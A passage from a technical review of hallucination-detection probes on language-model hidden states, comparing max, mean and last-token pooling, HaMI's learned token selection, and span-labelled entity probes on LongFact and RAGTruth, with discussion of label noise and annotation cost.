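Max pooling beats mean pooling in all twelve settings, by about 0.02 on average. The two detectors have the same architecture and tuning budget, so the pooling rule probably explains the difference. Max pooling also beats the last-token probe in every setting except BioASQ with the 70B model.

Mean pooling beats the last-token probe by 0.013 to 0.044 in all eight settings with the smaller models. It never does so with the 70B model, where the last-token probe leads by 0.023 on TriviaQA but only 0.001 on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, mean pooling used layer 76 of the 70B model's 80 layers, while the last-token probe used layer 36. Using such a late layer probably lowered mean pooling's score only slightly, because the validation scores were nearly flat around their peak.

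The comparison with the last token is less controlled than the one between the two pooling rules, because the classifier changes along with the tokens. Fujikawa and Sato also tested SAPLMA, an older detector that applies a four-layer neural network to the last token. With the 12B model, SAPLMA averages 0.864 over the four datasets, nearly halfway between the linear probe (0.849) and mean pooling (0.882). With the 8B model, SAPLMA does slightly worse than the linear probe, so a more flexible classifier doesn't explain that model's gain from averaging.

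The amount of training data may matter too. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so their detectors have fewer wrong answers to learn from. On TriviaQA, the 70B model's detectors have 343 and the 8B model's have 996. A pooling detector has to learn 256 features, while a linear probe learns one direction. Within each of the three models, mean pooling does better relative to the last token on the two datasets with the most wrong training answers than on the other two. But those two datasets, SQuAD and Natural Questions, are also the hardest, and their difficulty could also explain the pattern.

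### Why the maximum needs learned features

Max pooling loses its advantage when applied directly to the hidden states. Fujikawa and Sato tested two versions of the network. One computed features at each token and then pooled them. The other pooled the raw hidden states first and computed features from the result.

With mean pooling, computing the features before rather than after pooling changed the AUROC by at most 0.002. This is unsurprising because the network's first layer has only one nonlinear step, which sets negative values to zero. With max pooling, computing the features first raised the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.057, and the largest gain was for the 70B model on TriviaQA, from 0.880 to 0.937. Max pooling on raw hidden states had a lower AUROC than mean pooling in nine of the twelve settings.

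A raw maximum takes the highest value in each dimension separately, so the pooled vector can combine values from many tokens and may resemble none of them. It also discards unusually low values, which could be just as informative. A learned feature can give a dimension a negative weight, so that a low value produces a high score. It can also respond to a pattern across many dimensions at one token, which a raw maximum may break up before classification.

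This helps explain why Sadeghi and Becker found max pooling much worse than the last token. They tested ready-made answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Taking the highest token score lowered the AUROC by 0.051 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.092 on Qwen3.5-9B and 0.101 on Gemma-3-12B. They scored every token with the last token's direction, which may not suit earlier tokens. Taking the highest score from a direction fitted to averaged hidden states never beat the last token either. Neither version used max pooling while training the detector, as Fujikawa and Sato did, so the two results don't conflict.

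### Training on the top-scoring tokens

A detector can also learn which tokens to read. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, introduced HaMI, which uses multiple instance learning, so it needs a label only for the whole response. A two-layer neural network scores every token, and HaMI averages the k highest scores, where

k = ⌊0.1 × length⌋ + 1.

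This is about a tenth of the tokens in a long response, two tokens in a ten-token answer, and one token in any shorter answer.

Training pairs wrong responses with correct ones and minimises

1 − (average of the top k scores in the wrong response) + (average of the top k scores in the correct response).

Suppose the two highest scores are 0.8 and 0.6 in a ten-token wrong answer, and 0.3 and 0.1 in a ten-token correct one. The averages are 0.7 and 0.2, so the loss is 1 − 0.7 + 0.2, or 0.5. Training pushes the first two scores up and the last two down, and the other sixteen tokens don't affect this part of the loss. The two tokens from the correct answer are the ones that look most like errors, so the network learns from its most likely false alarms. The scores change after each update, so different tokens may enter the top k.

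A second term in the loss penalises differences between the scores of neighbouring tokens. This makes the choice of tokens less precise, because a high score at the answer tends to raise the scores of the words next to it. In an example from the paper, the selected tokens are at or near the exact answer, but one example can't show how often that happens.

Niu and colleagues compared HaMI with three fixed token positions. They trained on about 1,900 answers per dataset and tested on about 400. The table also includes HaMI without uncertainty weighting, from a separate test in the same paper.

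| Readout | TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA, Mistral-Nemo-12B | SQuAD, Llama-3.1-8B | SQuAD, Mistral-Nemo-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token | 0.849 | 0.844 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| Next-to-last generated token | 0.878 | 0.849 | 0.778 | 0.807 |
| Last generated token | 0.890 | 0.873 | 0.804 | 0.825 |
| Learned selection, weighted | 0.897 | 0.903 | 0.826 | 0.837 |
| Learned selection, unweighted | 0.854 | 0.883 | 0.783 | 0.813 |
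| Mean answer length | 10 tokens | 13.5 tokens | 17.5 tokens | 15 tokens |

Learned selection beats the last token by 0.007 to 0.030 in AUROC. With 400 test answers, of which perhaps a quarter are wrong, an AUROC near 0.89 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the lead of 0.007 on TriviaQA with Llama means little. Niu and colleagues argue that the method becomes more effective as answers get longer, but its lead over the last token doesn't rise steadily with length. From the shortest answers to the longest, the leads are 0.007, 0.030, 0.012 and 0.022.

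### How much of HaMI's score comes from uncertainty weighting

The score of 0.897 on TriviaQA comes from combining token selection with a separate error signal. For each question, Niu and colleagues sampled several answers and calculated P, the share that agreed in meaning with the answer under test. They then multiplied every hidden state in that answer by 1 + P, so the hidden states double in length if all the samples agree and grow by about 17% if only one in six does. The detector can therefore learn to recognise an unreliable answer partly from the length of its hidden states, whichever tokens it selects.

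Without this weighting, HaMI scores 0.854 on the same data. The last token's score of 0.890 is higher, probably because the fixed positions also used the weighting. SAPLMA, which reads the unweighted last token, scores only 0.835 on this data.

In the original paper, unweighted HaMI beat SAPLMA in all twelve settings, usually by about 0.02 or less. Two larger gains, 0.093 on SQuAD and 0.065 on BioASQ, came with the 70B model. When Fujikawa and Sato retested both detectors, SAPLMA scored higher in all four settings with that model. SAPLMA's score on BioASQ was 0.748 in the original paper and 0.900 in the retest, a far bigger difference than any that token selection produced. The studies used different amounts of training data and compressed the 70B model's weights differently, but the size of the difference suggests that the last-token baseline was unusually weak in the original paper.

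The second study also gives the best estimate of what selection adds on its own. Unweighted HaMI beat the linear probe at the last token in six of the twelve short-answer settings, lost in five and tied in one. Mean pooling beat it in eleven. Selecting a few top-scoring tokens therefore has no clear advantage over averaging when answers are only a sentence long.

Weighting also slows scoring. On one A100 GPU, max pooling scored at least 2,500 answers per second from stored hidden states, while weighted HaMI scored fewer than one because it had to generate additional answers and compare their meanings.

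### The missing exact-answer baseline

In Fujikawa and Sato's experiments, max pooling beat a probe at the last token, which Orgad and colleagues had already found to be a weaker position than the exact answer tokens. Fujikawa and Sato call this baseline "LLMs Know", after the paper by Orgad and colleagues that introduced the exact-answer method, so the name could wrongly suggest that max pooling beat a probe at the exact answer tokens.

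Both studies use TriviaQA and closely related base models. Orgad and colleagues gained 0.05 on base Llama-3-8B by reading the exact answer token instead of the last token. Fujikawa and Sato gained 0.045 on base Llama-3.1-8B by replacing the last token with max pooling. This comparison is too indirect to rank the two methods. At least half of the answers in Fujikawa and Sato's study had five tokens or fewer, so the last token was already close to the answer, and their last-token probe scored 0.879, compared with 0.77 for Orgad and colleagues.

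HaMI's comparison has the same gap. Niu and colleagues object that the exact-answer method depends on the language model that extracts the answer, but they don't measure how much a probe would gain from the extraction. In a ten-token answer, HaMI's top two tokens could be the two tokens of a name, and then both methods would read nearly the same hidden states. The top two tokens could also be words before the name that show the model's uncertainty.

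### Answers of several hundred tokens

Pooling has a larger advantage on long answers. Fujikawa and Sato tested this on LongFact, a set of prompts for detailed factual answers. In one setting, they requested about 180 words in three numbered points and limited answers to 256 tokens. In the other, they requested about 750 words in ten points and limited answers to 1,024 tokens. If an answer reached the limit, they cut it back to its last complete sentence.

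| Model and limit | Mean length | Last token | HaMI, unweighted | Mean pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 | 188 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 | 391 | 0.748 | 0.818 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, 256 | 237 | 0.619 | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.750 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, 1,024 | 922 | 0.669 | 0.716 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 256 | 241 | 0.655 | 0.730 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
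| Llama-3.3-70B, 1,024 | 983 | 0.720 | 0.783 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

The last token does worst in all six rows. The 30-token limit in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* cut off many answers mid-sentence, but the answers here nearly always end with a complete sentence. The last token can therefore be a poor readout even when it ends a complete sentence. An answer with ten points makes many separate claims, and the last token directly follows only one of them.

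Max pooling scores highest in every row, beating mean pooling by 0.010 to 0.121. With 256 features, it can pick up different errors from different parts of the answer. Learned selection also does better here than on short answers, and it beats the last token in every row. It averages over about 25 tokens in a 240-token answer and nearly 100 in a 983-token answer, so it too can combine evidence from many places.

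Most of the scores are higher at the longer limit, but length may not be the reason, because the prompts and the share of wrong answers also changed. At the longer limit, the 70B model produced only 35 wrong answers for training and 75 for testing. With 75 wrong test answers, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, even without allowing for the test set having up to five answers per question. The 0.022 gap between the last token and mean pooling in the bottom row could easily be due to chance, and so could max pooling's 0.005 lead over HaMI.

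The labels are also less reliable than those for short answers. LongFact has no reference answers, so GPT-5 mini judged each response from memory. Under the original LongFact prompts, it labelled 83.6% of the 12B model's answers and 72.8% of the 70B model's answers as hallucinated. When the prompt asked for 180 words in three points, these shares fell to 12.3% and 14.8%. Accuracy alone can hardly explain this drop, which suggests that the judge's verdicts depend heavily on the form of the answer. A pooling detector may have partly learned to recognise that form.

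### Ready-made answers favour the last token

Two studies found that reading the last token worked better than averaging over tokens, and both used answers that the model hadn't written. Sadeghi and Becker paired TruthfulQA questions with the true and false answers listed in the dataset. They estimated their directions from 2,944 answers and tested on about half as many, with no question in both sets. For mean pooling, they averaged only the answer tokens.

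In *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models*, Yocam, Vaidyan and Wang (2026) used 300 texts from TruthfulQA and 300 from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. Each text contained a question followed by an answer. They split the texts into three equal parts, so each logistic regression had about 200 training examples.

| Study | Model | Last token | Mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.957 | 0.941 |
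| Sadeghi and Becker | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | 0.956 |
| Yocam and colleagues | OPT-125M | 0.754 | 0.627 |
| Yocam and colleagues | Phi-3-mini | 0.888 | 0.648 |
| Yocam and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.898 | 0.862 |
| Yocam and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.905 | 0.798 |

Sadeghi and Becker found small losses from averaging, and the difference on Qwen was not statistically significant. Yocam and colleagues found losses of 0.04 to 0.24. One likely reason for the larger losses is that their average seems to have included the question, since they describe it as an average over the sequence. The question's hidden states are the same whether a true or a false answer follows, so they can't help separate the two. If a question has 15 tokens and its answer has five, the answer supplies only a quarter of the average.

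The small training set probably made the problem worse. With 200 examples and thousands of dimensions, logistic regression can easily fit accidental differences between questions, and averaging in the question tokens would give it more of those differences to fit.

### Why averaging helps on some answers and hurts on others

Whether the model wrote the answer probably matters more than length. When a model answers a question itself, its hidden states already contain information about its chance of success at the end of the question, as the probes in the ten-dataset comparison show. Each later token can provide another reading of the same uncertainty, and averaging these readings reduces noise.

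TruthfulQA, by contrast, lists several ready-made answers to each question, some true and some false. If a true and a false answer begin with the same words, the shared part can't help a probe tell them apart. The last token comes after the word that distinguishes them, and soon after it in a short answer. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of text with everything else held constant.

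Length has a less consistent effect. The short-answer results appear to fit the dilution calculation, in which averaging gets worse as the number of uninformative tokens grows. Across four datasets, mean pooling scores an average of 0.033 higher than the last token with the 12B model, whose answers average 12 tokens, and 0.023 higher with the 8B model, whose answers average 16. It scores 0.010 lower with the 70B model, whose answers average 29. The 70B model usually followed the instruction to write a complete sentence, while many of the 8B model's answers to TriviaQA were little more than a name.

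Within a single model, however, the pattern disappears. The 12B model's answers average 5.5 tokens on TriviaQA and 15.8 on BioASQ, yet mean pooling gains about 0.02 on both. On LongFact, where answers are many times longer, mean pooling beats the last token in every test. This is probably because a 900-token answer may contain errors in several places, far from the last token, whereas a one-sentence answer usually contains only one name or number that can be wrong.

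### Results for properties other than truthfulness

Averaging should do better for properties that run through a whole text. Sadeghi and Becker ran the same comparison on the sentiment of Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, and the mean scored 0.006 to 0.015 above the last token in all three models. None of the differences was significant after correction for the number of tests. Still, the difference ran in the opposite direction from the one for truthfulness, with the same models and method, perhaps because a reviewer's opinion shows in every part of a review.

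*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 properties, including academic tone, toxicity and sentiment but not truthfulness. It used linear classifiers, and most passages had 300 to 500 tokens. Across Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the average scores were 0.770 for the mean, 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for the maximum. The maximum's lower score agrees with the finding that it works poorly on raw hidden states.

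Whether the mean or the last token scores higher also depends on the model. On Llama, the last token scored 0.777 and the mean 0.767, while on Mistral the last token scored 0.751 and the mean 0.768. These scores are averaged over 17 properties, and the differences on some properties are larger. Six properties were so easy that every competitive rule did well, and on several others all of these rules were near or below chance. On properties of medium difficulty, the best rule, which combines windows of tokens, beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113.

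Agarwal also varied the method of computing the direction. The best and worst methods differed by 0.147, about nine times the gap between the best pooling rule and the last token. Researchers who change the pooling rule and the training method together could therefore mistake an effect of training for an effect of position.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compared the last token, the mean and attention pooling on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attention pooling learns a weight for each token and averages the hidden states with those weights. The best choice again varied between probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes conversations, and also between datasets. The high-stakes training data is an example of dilution, because 53% of its tokens were chat-format markers that were identical in both classes. The researchers therefore removed these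 markers before pooling.

### Two results that are easy to overread

*What are Models Thinking about?* reports much higher accuracy from reading short windows of tokens. With Llama-2-7B on HaluEval, detectors that used the last token or aggregated all tokens had an accuracy of 0.51. A detector that examined overlapping four-token windows and flagged the response if any window looked wrong reached 0.87. With Vicuna-7B, accuracy rose from 0.52 or less to 0.89.

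The classes were roughly balanced, so 0.51 is about what guessing would give. Other studies consistently get far better results from the last token, which suggests a problem with those baselines. The detector also combined hidden states with attention patterns and output probabilities, so its results don't show how much pooling hidden states helped on its own. The improvement from 0.51 to 0.87 is therefore weak evidence about which tokens a truthfulness probe should read.

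In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found that averaging over tokens worked better than using any single token, but despite the title they didn't measure truthfulness. In the main experiment, they gave Qwen3-14B image captions and asked it to imagine the scenes. They averaged the final-layer hidden states over 128 generated tokens and compared the result with vectors an image model computed from the matching pictures.

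The comparison uses two tables of similarities. If u_i is the language model's vector for caption i and v_i is the image model's vector for the matching picture, the entries are

K_ij = u_i · u_j and L_ij = v_i · v_j.

Alignment is high when captions with similar vectors belong to pictures with similar vectors. Averaging over the generated tokens gave an alignment of 0.410, compared with 0.184 for averaging over the prompt. Wang and colleagues also found that combining the first, middle and final thirds of a response gave better alignment than any one third. This was also true for mathematics and science questions, where the reference vectors came from correct solutions.

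Even those tests don't show whether an average separates right answers from wrong ones. Two attempts at the same geometry problem can use nearly the same words and methods and differ only in the final number. Both would resemble the correct solution and could align well with it. Averaging strengthens what the tokens of a response have in common, such as its topic. This helps to match a caption with a picture, but for a truthfulness probe the topic is often noise.

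## Long answers in which the false words are marked

A long biography can contain dozens of names and dates, some right and some wrong, so it has no single exact answer for a probe to read. Span labels mark which details are false, whereas the LongFact results for pooled detectors rely on labels for whole responses. With span labels, researchers can treat each name or date as a separate answer.

### How names, dates and citations get their labels

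Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on labels for entities, meaning people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations. They chose entities over whole claims because an entity is an exact stretch of the response. Fact-checking systems that split a text into claims usually reword it, so the claims no longer line up with the original tokens.

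Obeso and colleagues added about ten times as many prompts to the 2,280 in LongFact, covering specialised topics, biographies, requests for references and American court cases. Models wrote answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet then copied out each entity, searched the web for evidence and labelled the entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Obeso and colleagues counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated. A real name also counted as an error if it was wrong in its sentence. They discarded any entity that they couldn't match to the text of the response.

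Claude was instructed to mark the shortest possible span, but the median span is five tokens long, and about one in ten has 13 or more. Some errors can't be narrowed down to a name. For example, "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" names a real institution and is false only if the person wasn't elected to it that year. In such cases Claude often marked the whole phrase.

### From every token in a span to the highest-scoring one

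The probe is linear. It reads each token i at a layer about 95% of the way up the model and outputs p_i, the probability that the token belongs to a false entity. The training labels can mark correct tokens as false. Suppose a response says that someone was "born in 2002", the true year is 2001, and the model splits the year into "20" and "02". The span label marks all four tokens as false, although only "02" is wrong.

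Obeso and colleagues handle this with a loss in two parts:

L = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i·BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i over the tokens in s).

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p for an item labelled false and −log(1 − p) for any other. The first sum covers every token in the response. A token's label y_i is 1 inside a hallucinated entity and 0 elsewhere, and its weight w_i is 10 inside any entity and 1 outside. The second sum covers the entities s and uses only each entity's highest token score. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1.

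Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of "born in 2002" the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Before weighting, their token losses add up to about 5.9, nearly all of it from the three tokens that aren't wrong. The loss on the highest score is only 0.11, so training on it leaves the probe almost unchanged. If the year were right, the loss on the highest score would be 2.30, and training would lower the score of "02".

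The token part of the loss comes first because it gives the probe steady feedback on every token, whereas the highest score in a span means little before the probe has learned anything. By the end of training, only the highest-scoring token in each entity matters, which makes this multiple instance learning with an entity as the group. HaMI searches a whole response for informative tokens, but this method searches only about five tokens at a time. Obeso and colleagues cite the exact-answer result as a reason for this design, but they don't report how often the highest score falls on an entity's last token.

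Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, reused the annotations and tested a softer span loss, which gives more weight to higher-scoring tokens instead of keeping only the top one. Removing this loss lowered the AUROC by 0.013 and the share of errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate by 0.17. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's accuracy and AUROC agree to four decimal places for all eight probe results. Two different measures would almost never match this closely, so at least one column is probably wrong.

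In a small, informal test of token labels, a researcher used one Claude model to write questions with right and wrong answers, and another to mark the false tokens in about 100 of the wrong answers. A probe trained on Qwen2.5-0.5B with these labels mostly gave high scores to the wrong words and low scores elsewhere. Probes trained on averaged hidden states or on the last token gave scores that spread across the sentence. The test set was tiny and narrow, the researcher also used it to choose settings, and the token-trained probe didn't transfer reliably to other kinds of sentence.

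### Results on long answers

The table gives the AUROC that Obeso and colleagues report, first for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. HealthBench contains medical questions and MATH contains mathematics problems, and neither was in the training data.

| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 / 0.706 | 0.651 / 0.645 | 0.902 / 0.812 | 0.714 / 0.780 |
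| Entropy | 0.742 / 0.712 | 0.665 / 0.647 | 0.938 / 0.842 | 0.782 / 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 / 0.714 | 0.654 / 0.604 | 0.910 / 0.810 | 0.852 / 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 / 0.867 | 0.856 / 0.873 | 0.918 / 0.948 | 0.845 / 0.864 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.894 / 0.905 | 0.896 / 0.906 | 0.965 / 0.983 | 0.885 / 0.875 |

Perplexity is high when the model gave its chosen token a low probability, and entropy is high when the model spread its probability over many tokens. For both measures and for the probes, an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. On long answers, semantic entropy measures how much ten new continuations, starting just before the entity, differ in meaning. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the language model's layers, so the probe in the last row reads a modified model rather than a frozen one.

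On LongFact, the linear probe beats the best baseline by 0.09 on the smaller model and 0.15 on the larger one. Its advantage is less consistent on other datasets. Entropy beats it on TriviaQA with the smaller model, and semantic entropy narrowly beats it on MATH. The TriviaQA scores are high partly because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

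The LongFact scores compare false entities with true ones at locations the annotator supplied. False alarms on ordinary words don't count, so a monitor that reads every token could do worse than the AUROC suggests. Even among entities, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the true ones catches only 59% of the false ones on the smaller model and 65% on the larger.

Training probes on short answers doesn't replace training them on long answers with labeled spans. Linear probes trained only on the answer spans of TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on LongFact than probes trained on long answers, regardless of the number of training examples. When probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones, they scored less than 0.05 below probes trained on short answers.

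### Rewriting a response as separate claims

In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) split each response into separate statements, which Obeso and colleagues had avoided. They used GPT-4o-mini to write statements that make sense on their own, with names in place of pronouns. They then ran each statement afresh through a language model, and a probe used one of the statement's tokens to predict whether it was true. Automatic checkers that searched Wikipedia or the web supplied the labels.

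On Llama-3.1-8B, the best validation AUROC was 0.551 at a statement's first token, 0.771 at the next-to-last and 0.797 at the last. The low score at the first token is unsurprising, because nothing has been claimed by that point in a sentence such as "Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences", one of the false claims. The last token comes directly after the words that make the statement true or false, as in Marks and Tegmark's ready-made sentences. Han and colleagues also attribute the last token's higher score to the rewritten claims always ending in punctuation.

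The method turns a long answer into many short ones, each with a usable last token. The probe never reads the original hidden states, so the method also works on text from closed models, but it can't use uncertainty that was present only while the model wrote the answer. Probes trained on LongFact claims reached 0.736 on biographies with the 8B model and 0.758 with Llama-3.1-405B. These figures aren't comparable with those of Obeso and colleagues, who tested on different data and scored entities.

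### The first false token on RAGTruth

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) found that the start of a false span is a better place to read than its end. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the end of an answer is the best place to read. The paper used RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions that models wrote from supplied documents. Annotators marked the spans that contradict the documents or have no support in them.

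Snel and Oh ran the responses of three Llama-2 chat models and Mistral-7B-Instruct back through the same models to recover their output scores. They then grouped the false tokens by position in the marked span and tested how well simple measures such as entropy separated each group from true tokens. The first false token had an AUROC close to 0.8 in every model. Later tokens had AUROCs only slightly above 0.5, although the median span had six to eight tokens. Within individual responses, the result for the first token varied widely.

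A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 isn't a good alarm when first false tokens are so rare. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tested detectors that read RAGTruth responses one token at a time, using features of the text and output probabilities. Every detector caught fewer than a third of the hallucination onsets when allowed one false alarm per 100 true tokens. The best detectors flagged the onsets they caught an average of 11 to 13 tokens late, after a typical false span has ended.

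The first token also works well on short questions. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) measured how concentrated the output probabilities were at the first meaningful token of the answer. On TriviaQA and PopQA, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this measure matched or slightly beat a method that samples ten more answers and checks whether they agree. Response length therefore can't be the main reason why one study favours the first token and another the last.

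### Output probabilities and hidden states

A more likely reason is that the studies read different signals. The probability of a name with three tokens is

P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · P(t₃ | t₁, t₂),

where every factor also depends on the earlier text. Only the first factor measures how well the start of the name fits the question. The later ones mostly measure how well the name continues. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Connecticut gives "Hart" a probability of 0.9 and then "ford" 0.99, while it gives "New" 0.05 and then "Haven" 0.9. The first tokens differ by a factor of 18, but the second tokens look almost equally confident.

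*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which the false answer to a request for information about Obama is "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". Llama-3-8B assigns almost no probability to the tokens of "Harry Potter", but its confidence rises later in the title. Averaging over the whole title would hide the mismatch with the question.

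A hidden state at the end of the name doesn't have this limitation. At "Haven", attention can combine the question with the complete name, and a probe can learn to detect whether they match even if "Haven" was easy for the model to predict. This fits the results of Orgad and colleagues, whose probes did better at the last exact answer token than at the first or at the token before it.

The entropy and the probe also depend on hidden states at different positions. A model computes the probabilities for a token from the hidden state at the token before it. Snel and Oh's best signal, the entropy at the first false token, therefore comes from the hidden state just before the false span, when the model hasn't yet written anything false. A probe at the first false token reads a state computed after the model has chosen that token.

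Output uncertainty is highest where the plausible alternatives diverge, which is often the first token but can be a later one in some names and dates. In "born in 2002", for example, the entropy may be low at "born", "in" and "20" and peak at "02", the last token. Taking the lowest token probability in the answer selects that point automatically, which may explain why this method matched the probe on TriviaQA with base models.

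### Labels and comparison groups

The labels also differ. Orgad and colleagues give the whole response one label and compare the same position in right and wrong answers. In RAGTruth, every token in a false span counts as false, even words such as "in" or "the" that would fit equally well in a true sentence. Including these words lowers the scores of later positions, even if the token that completes a false name is easy to detect.

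The choice of true tokens for the comparison matters even more. Snel and Oh compare first false tokens with true tokens of every kind, most of which are easy to predict from the words around them. The start of a name is hard to predict even when the name is right, so part of the AUROC of 0.8 may come from recognising that a new name or number is beginning. Snel and Oh checked that true text doesn't show the same pattern, but they grouped its tokens by position in the response, not by position in a true name.

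Entropy reaches 0.71 to 0.74 on LongFact in Obeso and colleagues' test, where the task is to tell false entities from true ones. That is lower than 0.8, as this explanation predicts, but the models and texts also differ.

Probes on hidden states can also do better at the first token, which complicates the explanation. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, labelled each token as true, the start of a false span or the continuation of one. A small neural network classified the tokens one at a time from the hidden states of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its AUROC was 0.900 for starts and 0.716 for continuations. But this test also compares starts with all other tokens, so the network could raise its score a lot by recognising where a phrase begins. The result doesn't show that a probe separates false names from true ones better at the first token than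 at the last.

A detector can also use evidence from earlier tokens to judge later ones. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, found that in RAGTruth the word after a false word is also false 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a true word. A network that scored each word separately, using text features and another model's probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.765. A network of similar size that processed the words as a sequence reached 0.840. A language model's own attention could also carry evidence forward, so a hidden state late in a false span may be informative where the entropy is not.

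The two findings are therefore compatible. A probe can work best at the start of a false name for detecting the model's uncertainty, and at the end for judging whether the completed name is correct. None of these studies tests this directly by comparing hidden states at the first and last tokens of false names with those of true names.

### Hidden states from a model that only reads

Gupta and Buscaldi also tested whether one model's hidden states can reveal false spans in another model's text. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which for random guessing equals the share of tokens that start a false span. The hidden states of Gemma 2 (2B) gave 0.471 on SmolLM2's answers, compared with 0.362 for SmolLM2's own and 0.024 for guessing.

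Gemma may have more factual knowledge than SmolLM2, so they also ran SmolLM2 on answers generated by the larger Mistral-7B. The best result was 0.242 with SmolLM2's hidden states and 0.221 with Mistral's. With the network that processes one token at a time, Mistral's states did better, 0.172 to 0.130. The test contained only 57 starts of false spans and used one random seed, so neither difference establishes which model's hidden states work better.

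Obeso and colleagues have stronger evidence that the signal carries over between models. Their LoRA detectors usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC when applied to another model's answers. A second model can detect the first model's uncertainty only through the text, so much of what these detectors use must be available to any model that processes that text. This fits the idea that a hidden state at the end of a name reflects an assessment of that name.

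### What span labels cost

Labelling one long answer cost Obeso and colleagues about $0.70 and took 45 seconds. They labelled 8,000 long training answers from each of their two main models, for about $5,600 per model, and 22,000 across all five models, for about $15,400 in total. For a trivia answer, searching the text for the reference answer is often enough.

Han and colleagues paid about $6.60 per 1,000 claims, so the 3,374 training claims for Llama-3.1-8B cost roughly $22. Much of the difference in cost comes from the number of examples, and a claim is also much shorter than an answer of up to 2,048 tokens. Developers can also reuse labels across models. A detector on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's annotated answers as when trained on Mistral's own, with differences of at most 0.02.

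### How annotation errors affect the scores

A person who checked 50 of the entity labels with web searches agreed with Claude on 84%, but with so few labels the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. In a larger check, Obeso and colleagues had a language model reword Wikipedia passages and insert 904 errors. Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

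Missed errors and false flags have different effects. Claude correctly labelled every span it marked that contained an inserted error, so it missed only the errors it never marked. In training, the tokens of a missed error count as ordinary true text, though their lower weight limits the damage. These tokens don't count towards the score in testing.

True entities that Claude wrongly labels false limit the measured AUROC. Suppose 30% of the marked entities are really false and Claude labels all of these correctly, but it also labels 15.8% of the true ones false. Then only 73% of the entities labelled false are really false. A perfect detector would rank those above every true entity, but it would do no better than chance at separating the wrongly labelled entities from the other true ones. Its measured AUROC would be 0.73 + 0.27/2, or about 0.87, which is the linear probe's score on the 70B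 model.

The LoRA version scores 0.905, so either Claude makes fewer such mistakes on real answers or the detector has partly learned to predict them. It could learn this if, for example, Claude tends to flag obscure but correct names. Relabelling 224 test answers with the stronger Claude Opus 4 raised the scores by about 0.01, which is mildly reassuring, but two models from the same company may make similar mistakes.

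Annotators disagree even more about which tokens in a mathematical solution are wrong. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) used the average of labels from GPT-5 and o3 as their reference. They considered these models too expensive to label the training data, so they used four cheaper ones. On a set of 500 problems, the cheaper models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 44 to 71 out of 100. GPT-5 scored only 87, even though the reference included its own labels.

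Min and colleagues took a weighted average of the four cheaper models' labels and used it to train detectors that read the text. The smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 64, higher than three of the four models that supplied its labels. Combining annotators can therefore remove some of their individual errors, but not errors they share.

Disagreement about boundaries particularly affects which tokens count as first and last. If the right answer is "New York" and the model writes "New Haven", an annotator will probably mark the whole name as false. The first token marked false is then "New", which is also in the right answer, and the error begins one token later. Moving the start of a span by one token barely changes an entity's highest score, but it can change which token a study counts as the first.

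## Interventions that trace where the signal at the answer comes from

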